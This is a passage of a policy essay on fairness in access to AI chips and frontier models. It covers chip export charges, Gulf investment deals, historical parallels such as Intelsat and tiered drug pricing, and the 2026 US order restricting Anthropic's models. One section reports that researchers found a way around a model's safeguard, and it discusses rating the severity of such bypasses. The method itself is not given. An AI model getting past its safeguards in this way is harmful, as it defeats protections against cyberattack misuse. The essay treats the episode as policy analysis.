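The objective-criteria test applies to the terms of access as well as to access itself, and whether a condition can fairly differ between countries depends on its purpose. Some conditions reduce risk, such as security standards for a data centre, inspections, or a requirement that the operator check its customers. A supplier can fairly set stricter conditions of this kind for a country with a worse record of losing chips. Other conditions meet a need, chiefly lower prices for poorer countries. The rest benefit the supplier, such as a share of revenue or a promise to invest in the supplier's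 economy. Neither risk nor need justifies demanding these of one country and not another.

The same charge can have different effects depending on whether it is refundable. Suppose Valdune buys 20,000 chips at $30,000 each and the supplier asks for a further 25%, or $150 million. If the money is a deposit, and Valdune forfeits $7,500 for every chip that inspectors cannot find, it has a strong reason to guard the chips. If the supplier keeps the money regardless, the charge gives Valdune no additional reason to guard them.

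### A share of the revenue from China

The US government keeps the money it charges on AI chips sold to China. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. It relented in July, as part of what it called negotiations over rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. Until then, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump’s unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks* (2025), a company could not pay to get around export controls, however much revenue it lost. The deal cannot have raised much, because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

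In December Trump offered to let China buy the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% cut of sales. Hours earlier, while announcing the Texas smuggling case, the Justice Department had stressed the danger of letting China get such chips, as members of Congress pointed out in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo.

The government collects the 25% as an import duty, although TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. BIS's case-by-case review covers only chips shipped to China from the United States, so the chips must first enter the United States, where they owe the duty. The proclamation that created the duty, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and several other domestic uses. A buyer in India can have the same chip shipped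 directly from Taiwan and pay no American duty.

The official reason for the duty is that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, since it fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. But the duty exempts most of the imported chips that Americans use and falls on chips that are re-exported. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) offers the best available defence: a company could avoid the duty by making its China-bound chips in the United States. That might encourage some domestic manufacturing, but it seems a poor way to reduce American dependence on imports, because the chips would go to China.

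The charge may also be illegal. The 2018 law behind US export controls forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service considers both questions open, partly because the government collects the money at import and under a different law. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that the government has merely moved collection from licensing to customs. The companies that pay have little reason to sue, because if they won, the government could refuse the licences. Dong thinks others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies and American customers whose orders are late.

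Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). If the duty had applied to all of these sales, the US government would have received about $600 million. Nvidia stopped the shipments in November without giving a reason. China's government had also limited them. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

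The 25% is only one of the terms. The others, which the law firm Baker McKenzie lists, are a mixture.

| Term of sale to China since January 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|
| The buyer screens its customers, and the seller lists remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other places | Lowers the risk of misuse |
| The seller describes the physical security at the buyer's site | Lowers the risk of theft |
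| Cloud operators do not pass on model weights trained on the chips without permission | Lowers the risk of misuse |
| An American laboratory tests samples in the United States | Confirms the chip's limits, and brings it within reach of the duty |
| China and Macau get at most half as much of each chip as American buyers | Limits China's total and preserves the American lead |
| Sales to China do not delay American orders or take up factory capacity they need | Protects American buyers |
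| 25% import duty | Raises revenue |

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in an agency press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That is a reason for selling, and the screening and security conditions are meant to make the sale safer, but the duty is neither a reason to sell nor a safeguard.

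### Whether a payment undermines the security claim

A payment does not change what a chip can do or who will use it. If an H20 in a Chinese data centre endangers the United States, it is just as dangerous after Nvidia has paid the US government 15% of the price. If it is harmless, the government had no security reason to block the sale. *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, concludes that officials either overstated the risk or were willing to ignore it for gain. The think tank worries that lawmakers will dismiss the next real warning as another bargaining position. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, accused the government of "putting a price on our security concerns".

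Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that the H20 raised "no national security concerns" and thought similar deals might follow in other industries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test* (2025). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later made a milder version of the same argument about the H200, calling it a "suboptimal chip" and stressing that Nvidia's best products would stay off limits (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). But if the H20 was harmless in August 2025, the government needs another explanation for blocking it in April. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already offered one by publicly describing the chip restrictions as negotiating tools, according to WorldECR (2025), a journal on export controls.

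A better reply is that a state has several security interests and may trade one for another. American carmakers and arms manufacturers need Chinese rare earth magnets, and officials argued that they had to relax some export controls to get China to relax its own (Fortune (2025)). If a shortage of magnets would hurt American defence more than the extra H20s would help China's, selling the chips is sensible. Even American Action Forum accepts this as a proper calculation. This argument does not justify the 15% payment, though, because the payment did not help secure the magnets. Trading chips for magnets also gives China a reason to restrict minerals again the next time it wants better chips.

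One can also argue that a state may charge whatever it likes for what it controls. Trade law partly supports this, since the GATT permits export taxes. But the most-favoured-nation rule requires the same rate for every member, so a supplier that taxed only chips exported to China would have to rely on the security exception, and a panel could ask how the revenue plausibly protects security. A government that wants the freedom to bargain has a stronger case if it says openly that it is bargaining and does not cite security.

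One way to tell whether a supplier is managing risk or charging for access is to ask whether it would refuse an equally risky buyer that did not pay. The H20 and its Chinese customers were the same in August 2025 as in April, so risk alone cannot explain the change in US export policy. Charging for a sale that has already passed a published risk check does less damage to the supplier's credibility, because everyone can see that the charge is only a price.

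### Investment from the Gulf

In March 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later, during Trump's visit, the two governments announced an agreement on AI. The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules with American ones to prevent diversion. Reuters reported that about a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year under discussion would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

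The first licences were much smaller. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had issued some of them only after the Emirates made firm plans for matching investment. In November the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). A day earlier, the Saudi crown prince had raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

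Some of these terms lower a risk. The Emirates agreed to remove equipment made by Huawei, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to reach the chips through the network and also removes a competitor. The investment pledges don't affect where the chips go, and they are hard to use as a criterion. The Emirati pledge would average $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output, and outsiders can't easily tell new investment from spending that Emirati funds had already planned.

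Officials could have made a security argument for investment. A country with large assets in the United States has something to lose, because Washington could freeze them if the chips leaked to China. In that respect the investment works like Valdune's deposit. But a deposit of a few thousand dollars per chip would give the same kind of assurance, and a small country could afford it because the total would be proportional to its order.

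### The draft rule of March 2026

The Commerce Department said in March 2026 that it was discussing how to formalise the Gulf approach. Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft in which the requirements rose with the number of chips.

| Size of installation | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possibly a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster |
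| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export-control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The lower steps do fairly well on the objective-criteria test. The number of chips is easy to measure and bears on how much damage a diversion could do, and the steps would have applied to allies too. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule might help against smuggling, but that a requirement covering the whole world suggested the government wanted "negotiation leverage with allies". His objection is a problem for the test, because a supplier can usually satisfy equal treatment by imposing the same burden on countries that pose no risk.

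Reuters reported that the draft would require investment or security guarantees at the top step, while Fudan University's analysis, which draws on other press reports, describes both as compulsory. If a country could choose, a rich one could invest instead of meeting the security requirement, and the largest orders would get less scrutiny than medium-sized ones. If both were compulsory, the investment would be a charge for access that did nothing for security, but the buyer would still have to provide the guarantees.

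The US Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule on AI chip exports on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies. The withdrawal notice gave no explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official said the rule had only ever been a draft. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration (*US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*).

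When BIS upgraded the Emirates in July, after the draft had lapsed, it still cited their investment among its reasons but did not say how much another country would have to invest for the same treatment. The draft would at least have tied investment to the same number of chips for everyone.

### Packages chosen in Washington

Three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department invited proposals under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had ordered in July 2025. Under the programme, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data storage, models, security measures and applications. Companies could apply for 90 days from 1 April. A "pre-set" group covers every part of the package and makes standing offers to buyers around the world, while an "on-demand" group forms for one deal and supplies only what that deal needs. The Secretary of Commerce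 chooses the groups after consulting other departments, including State and Energy.

Trump's order makes government loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk available to the chosen packages. Cheaper finance could help poor countries, which often pay high interest, but the order contains no measure of need. Applicants name the countries they want to sell to, and officials decide which proposals serve American interests.

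The package is itself a condition, because a ministry that wants cheap finance for computing power may have to take an American model and American software as well. Rich countries once similarly required aid recipients to spend the money on the donor's goods, and studies collected by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that this typically raised the cost by 15% to 30%. The bundle has some security value, since officials can vet one standard design more thoroughly than many improvised ones, but they could get that benefit by publishing the design and letting buyers choose any supplier that met it.

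### Intelsat's single price

Governments have provided a scarce technology on equal terms before. In the early 1960s, only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites. The UN General Assembly resolved in 1961 that satellite communication should be available to all nations without discrimination. In 1964, the United States and its partners founded Intelsat, which owned and operated satellites for international telephone and television traffic.

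Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, in force from 1973, each member paid for the system roughly in proportion to its use. Non-members could also use the satellites, and the agreement required Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same type of use. Senegal and France paid the same annual charge for one end of a telephone circuit, which fell from $32,000 in 1965 to under $5,000 by the early 1980s.

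The rate was the same on every route, so profits from the busy North Atlantic helped pay for links that carried little traffic. Poor countries therefore received a subsidy, although need was not a criterion in the rule. They still had to build their own ground stations, and national telephone monopolies could charge callers whatever they liked.

The uniform rate depended on Intelsat having few competitors. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private international satellite systems were in the US national interest. The private company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988, and the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened the same year. Competitors could serve the profitable routes and leave the rest to Intelsat. Intelsat's more than 140 member countries turned it into a private company in 2001. They kept a small intergovernmental body to see that the company kept serving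 poorly connected countries, some of which had contracts that protected their prices for 12 years. Intelsat was in bankruptcy from 2020 to 2022, and the Luxembourg satellite operator SES bought it in 2025.

An Intelsat for AI computing power would be vulnerable in the same way. If it charged Merrow and Germany the same rate while Merrow cost more to serve, a private cloud company could undercut it in Germany. Its members would have to either forbid competition, which nobody is likely to accept now, or openly subsidize service to Merrow.

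### Satellite pictures for everyone

The United States began photographing the Earth's surface from its Landsat satellites in 1972 and sold the images to anyone. Some developing countries objected that a foreign company could learn more about their minerals than they knew themselves, and wanted a right to refuse. In 1986 the UN General Assembly instead adopted, without a vote, a set of principles under which a country should have access to images of its own territory "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms". The principles are not binding and cover only natural resources, land use and the environment.

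Congress had already required equal terms by law in 1984, when it arranged to hand sales of Landsat satellite images to a private company. The law barred delivery, financing or other arrangements that favoured one buyer over another. The company, EOSAT, complied and raised its prices for everyone, until a detailed image cost more than $4,000. An oil company could easily pay that, but a university in Nairobi usually could not. Congress returned Landsat to government control in 1992, and the images have been free since 2008. Users downloaded about a million in the first free year, compared with about 25,000 sold in the government's best year.

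Equal terms lasted for Landsat, but they have never covered the much sharper images that private satellites now take. For about a week in March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had bought, while it was pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. The 1986 principles did not help Ukraine because it wanted the images for its defence. AI is similarly divided, since open models are free to download but suppliers choose which customers get the most capable systems.

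### Cheaper medicines for poorer countries

Drug companies often charge poor countries far less than rich ones, and most governments approve. In 2013 Merck offered its human papillomavirus vaccine for $4.50 a dose to countries that qualified for Gavi's support, while it cost more than $100 in the United States. A year later Gilead was charging $84,000 for a course of its hepatitis C drug in the United States and about $900 in Egypt, which was much poorer and had one of the world's highest infection rates. A country's income and infection rate are both measurable and bear directly on its need for a cheaper drug.

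But the companies usually set the tiers, and many middle-income countries pay prices that most of their patients cannot afford. Tiers can also protect a company from cheaper rivals. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered combination treatment for HIV at $350 a year, undercutting the discounts that patent holders had offered African governments. Suerie Moon and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2011 and found that competition from generic drugs generally lowered prices further than tiering did.

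Low prices in poor countries also encourage smuggling. In 2002 GlaxoSmithKline complained that traders had shipped HIV medicines meant for Africa back to Europe for resale. It later made some of its tablets for poor countries red so that customs officers could spot them. In 2003 the EU banned imports of medicines that companies sold cheaply to poor countries and marked with a special logo. To qualify, a medicine had to be sold at no more than a quarter of the average price in rich countries, or at production cost plus 15%.

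A discount on AI chips would create the same temptation. If Merrow paid $10,000 for a chip that sold for $30,000 elsewhere, a corrupt official could resell it for three times the price, even to a buyer outside China. Subscriptions are harder to resell in bulk, so lower prices suit them better. OpenAI introduced a cheaper version of its ChatGPT subscription in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, or less than $5, and brought it to the United States the following January for $8.

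Governments are less tolerant of unequal prices among rich countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration demanded that drug companies stop charging Americans more than patients in similarly wealthy countries. It defined these as OECD members whose output per person was at least 60% of the American level, which excluded Egypt and its $900 price.

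## Who may use the most capable models

Between 12 June and 1 July 2026, no customer could use Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from it and Anthropic had responded by shutting out everyone. Earlier in June, Anthropic had been choosing which organisations, in which countries, could use a related model that it thought too dangerous to release publicly. The government and Anthropic used different methods, for partly different reasons, to decide who could use these models.

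### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it. Anthropic added strong safeguards to Fable 5 and offered it to the public.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). That was too little time to sort its users by nationality.

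The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in Mondaq (2026). The first, a section of the 2018 export-control law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a BIS regulation, allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but Anthropic said he gave no specific details.

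Both grounds hold only if using a model over the internet counts as an export. As with rented computing power, BIS had advised companies that it does not, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests House members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

The government's best reply is that access can give away the technology itself, because a foreign company can train its own model on the answers it receives. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. BIS does not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order.

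### Why the line followed nationality

The government based the restriction on nationality because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents. Under the order, a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in California could have kept using Fable 5, while a British intelligence analyst in London could not.

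The rule works fairly well for a laboratory deciding which engineers may see a blueprint, since the employer knows who they are. It is harder to apply to Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people without needing to verify their nationality.

Nationality is also a poor criterion for the stated purpose. Lutnick wanted to keep the models from the military intelligence services of a few countries, but more than 95% of the world's people are foreign nationals under American law. The order treated Japan, Kenya and Russia exactly alike, as the strictest critics of favouritism want suppliers to do, but like the American shrimp ban, it applied one rule to countries whose conditions differed.

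A narrower order could have covered only users in the countries the regulation names and companies whose parent companies are based there. Some users would have hidden their location to evade it, but a foreign intelligence service could also evade a nationality rule by using an American's account.

The episode has made another such order easier to carry out. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to a second legal commentary in Mondaq (2026). With that data it could cut off foreigners while still serving Americans, who would then have less reason to object.

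### Whether comparable models got the same treatment

The order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and gave users only what they could already get elsewhere.

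Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. If that is right, Chinese military intelligence could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic was testing in its own defence, but more than 80 security executives and experts publicly supported it, and the government published no contrary results. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government reportedly had no plan to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities.

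The government had a better argument than that comparison suggests. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, so if they fail, they could expose abilities that a weaker model doesn't have. An official could reasonably think that a small gap in Fable 5's defences might lead to a larger one, and that GPT-5.5 was therefore not similarly situated. But that argument applied equally three days earlier, when Anthropic released the model. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

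The White House treated OpenAI more mildly, asking it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI did so for about two weeks, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Perhaps officials were following an unwritten rule of making requests of developers that cooperate and issuing orders to those that refuse to act on a reported weakness. That would be a respectable criterion, since any developer could meet it.

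Another possible explanation for the June order is retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Without a written criterion, nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right.

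On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether the feared ability was unique to one model, whether the Commerce Department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps.

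| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Vetted partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | US organisations on a government list, including their foreign staff | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks about others | The public |

On 26 June Lutnick exempted the organisations named in an annex to a second letter, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Access now depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality. A French engineer at an American company on the list could use the model with fewer safeguards, while her sister in Lyon could not use even the one with more. The published parts of the letter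 contain no rule for getting onto the list. The EU lost its case over tariff cuts for twelve countries because of the same defect.

Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests, and it said that government testers had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. These changes were relevant to the original concern, so the government had a factual basis for lifting the order. But Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed, and Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

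The negotiations involved only one company and one government. The government of Valdune had no way to get its citizens readmitted, no matter how good its cybercrime police were.

### A secret threshold

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told several agencies to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of America's electronic spying, decides the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with the government. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

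The administration finished the detailed framework in August but showed it only to participating companies. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unknown whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It excludes open models, although anyone in any country can run those.

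Despite this secrecy, a developer can ask whether its own model is covered, and officials may share their assessment with it, but a foreign government has no such right. If a power company in Valdune cannot get a new model, it may not know whether the developer rejected it, whether American officials left it off the list, or whether the 30 days are still running, though each would call for a different response.

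Keeping the tests secret stops developers from training on the questions and hostile governments from learning which hacking abilities most worry the NSA. A columnist in Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy on more sceptical grounds, arguing that the science of testing is too young to have produced much worth hiding, and that the framework's real use is to give the US government a head start on new offensive and defensive tools. If that is its purpose, no other country could earn equal treatment through good conduct.

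*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that the government publish the abilities that trigger a review of a model but keep the test questions secret, much as it has long published its thresholds for computers and encryption but not its methods of assessment. The rule for choosing trusted partners needs even less secrecy, because a hacker would gain nothing from learning that a partner must run critical infrastructure and store the model's findings securely.

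Britain's experience shows how uncertain access can be without such a rule. In September 2026 the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. The stated reason was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The next month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for a change, announced that the institute would again test models before release (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Nobody suggested that the institute had become more competent or secure in the meantime. Narayan warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

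### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners, mostly American companies such as Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers obtained a similar model. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

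On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each new organisation must meet the company's security requirements and maintain software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wanted organisations from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and health care, and suppliers whose code many other organisations use.

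This selection does better on the six questions than the June order. Its purpose is precise, and its main criterion serves that purpose. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk, instead of dividing places among countries, makes sense because a repair to widely used software protects its users everywhere, including in countries with no partner. The security requirement also serves the purpose, since a thief who broke into a careless partner's account could use the model for attacks.

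The evidence is harder to check because Anthropic did not name the new partners, set out its security requirements or explain how it estimated the number of people affected. The figure applies to "most" partners, so some must have qualified on other grounds. The announcement included no application procedure, though Anthropic said it planned to expand the programme further and eventually make models with similar abilities generally available.

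The Financial Times obtained a list of 14 countries, which Business Today reproduces: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All except India and Switzerland were also among the 18 favoured destinations in the Biden administration's chip rule. The list includes no African or Latin American country.

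The number of people at risk cannot fully explain that pattern. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, has more than 150 million users, so an attack on it could easily pass Anthropic's threshold. Brazilian organisations may have failed the security requirements, or the list may be incomplete. Anthropic also consulted the US government about the expansion. In May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that Washington had so far opposed wider access. An excluded Brazilian bank cannot find out which of these explanations applies.

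The 100-million mark also works against small countries. An attack that shut down every hospital and power station in Costa Rica would affect only about five million people. If Anthropic instead counted the share of a country's population at risk, Costa Rica's grid would rank near the top, but access to the model would protect fewer people in total. Both measures are objective, but choosing between them means judging whether the collapse of a whole country is worse than a partial failure spread over many. Anthropic could set aside some places for national systems that fall below the 100-million mark.

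Commercial ties may also influence who gets access. Bloomberg reported that the Indian software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services would get access, along with the Indian government's cyber-response team. Tata is a business partner of Anthropic and plans to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees. It maintains software for large organisations around the world, so it may well have qualified on merit, but only a published assessment could show that.

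### The EU agency's wait

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) helps protect 27 countries with about 450 million people, so it seems to meet the Glasswing criteria easily. It got access about five months after the first partners did.

By 11 May, European Commission officials had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without obtaining Mythos. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI developers should not be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI, because its model may have been less dangerous than Mythos and therefore easier to share.

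Anthropic may also have preferred testers it knew. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". A good record is a fair criterion, but an organisation can hardly build one without a model to test. A trial with an older model would solve that problem.

RUSI suggests that developers also hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it regulates them. Since 2 August the Commission has had full powers to demand access to models under the EU's AI Act. Waiting until the recipient can store a model's findings safely is a way to manage risk, but a developer might also delay to protect itself from scrutiny.

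According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA access. In early June, a source cited in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the two sides were working out how to make access secure. The Financial Times counted ENISA among the organisations granted access, but the agency could not yet use the model.

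When Lutnick lifted the order of 12 June, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for others. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, for defensive purposes only. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, but ENISA did not have it. According to Techzine's source, the British institute did not have it either.

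Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. A defender needs to repair its software before then, so a three-month wait used up between a quarter and half of the useful time. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was due to Anthropic, ENISA's own security arrangements or Washington. If Anthropic had published its security requirements in April, ENISA could have started meeting them then.

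### Ordinary rules on countries and ownership

Most users encounter a list of supported countries rather than a programme like Glasswing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish such a list, and all three have left out mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Countries are missing from companies' lists of supported countries for different reasons. Iran and North Korea are missing because of American sanctions. No general American law has forbidden selling chatbot subscriptions in China, although the Chinese government requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public there. In 2024 OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers who had been using its programming interface, and said little more than that China was not on its list. Some Chinese businesses could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

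Local regulators have also caused gaps in access. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month in 2023 after the Italian privacy authority objected to how it handled personal data. Google delayed its chatbot in the EU that year, also over privacy, and Anthropic opened its Claude app to EU users in May 2024, ten months after Americans and Britons got it. A government can decide whether a law that keeps a service out is worth keeping, but it can do very little when its country is left out because the market is small.

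The published lists mix these cases together. The companies could easily improve them by stating whether each missing country is left out because of sanctions, local law, security or commercial priority, although no general law requires this.

Anthropic has gone furthest in stating a criterion. In September 2025 it barred companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, even if the subsidiaries operate elsewhere. It was the first large American developer to announce such a rule. It said that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that Chinese-controlled companies could use its models to serve the military or train competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

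The ownership rule does quite well on the six questions. It has a stated purpose, and ownership is a reasonable sign of who controls a company. Outsiders can often check ownership in company registers, and a subsidiary in Singapore can regain access if its Chinese parent sells enough shares. The cost to Anthropic makes favouritism less likely, although keeping rivals from learning from its models' answers also serves its commercial interest. The 50% line is somewhat arbitrary, because a shareholder with 40% can control a company if the other owners each hold small stakes.

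The rule's weak part is its list of countries. Anthropic's stated reasons for including China would also cover any state that can secretly compel its companies to help its spies, and the United States has laws of that kind. Anthropic could answer that it fears particular governments, not such laws in general, but it would then need to say what conduct puts a government on the list and what would take it off.

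### Shared benchmarks

Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI argues that terms such as "trusted partner" and "preview access" can be political labels used in place of technical ones. She asks, for example, whether a review really takes 30 days or whether that was the period negotiators could agree on. She wants governments, developers and independent testers to agree on levels of access, and to publish what triggers a review and what an organisation must do to count as trusted. She starts from old rules of information security, such as giving people only the access they need, for only as long as they need it.

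Hurel thinks that a common standard would also protect developers. A company that negotiates alone with Washington has little power to refuse, but an agreed standard would give it a better argument. She concedes that standards bodies work slowly and suggests agreeing on a shared vocabulary and minimum disclosure first.

Anthropic has begun work on one part of this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They are drafting a scale that rates how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the weakness that led to the June order would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models gave the same help.

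A government could use such a scale to judge when to worry about a model, but not to decide which countries or organisations to cut off. Anthropic's call for rules that apply "equally across frontier model developers" also concerns only equality among sellers. Assessing users would require a second standard, covering how an organisation vets its staff, stores the flaws it discovers and reports a breach, and how many people depend on its software. ENISA, a bank in São Paulo and a ministry in Valdune could then all answer the same questions. Anthropic already checks the security of every new Glasswing partner, so it could start by publishing the requirements it uses.

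## Agreeing, bending and reviewing criteria: nuclear supply, financial lists and data transfers

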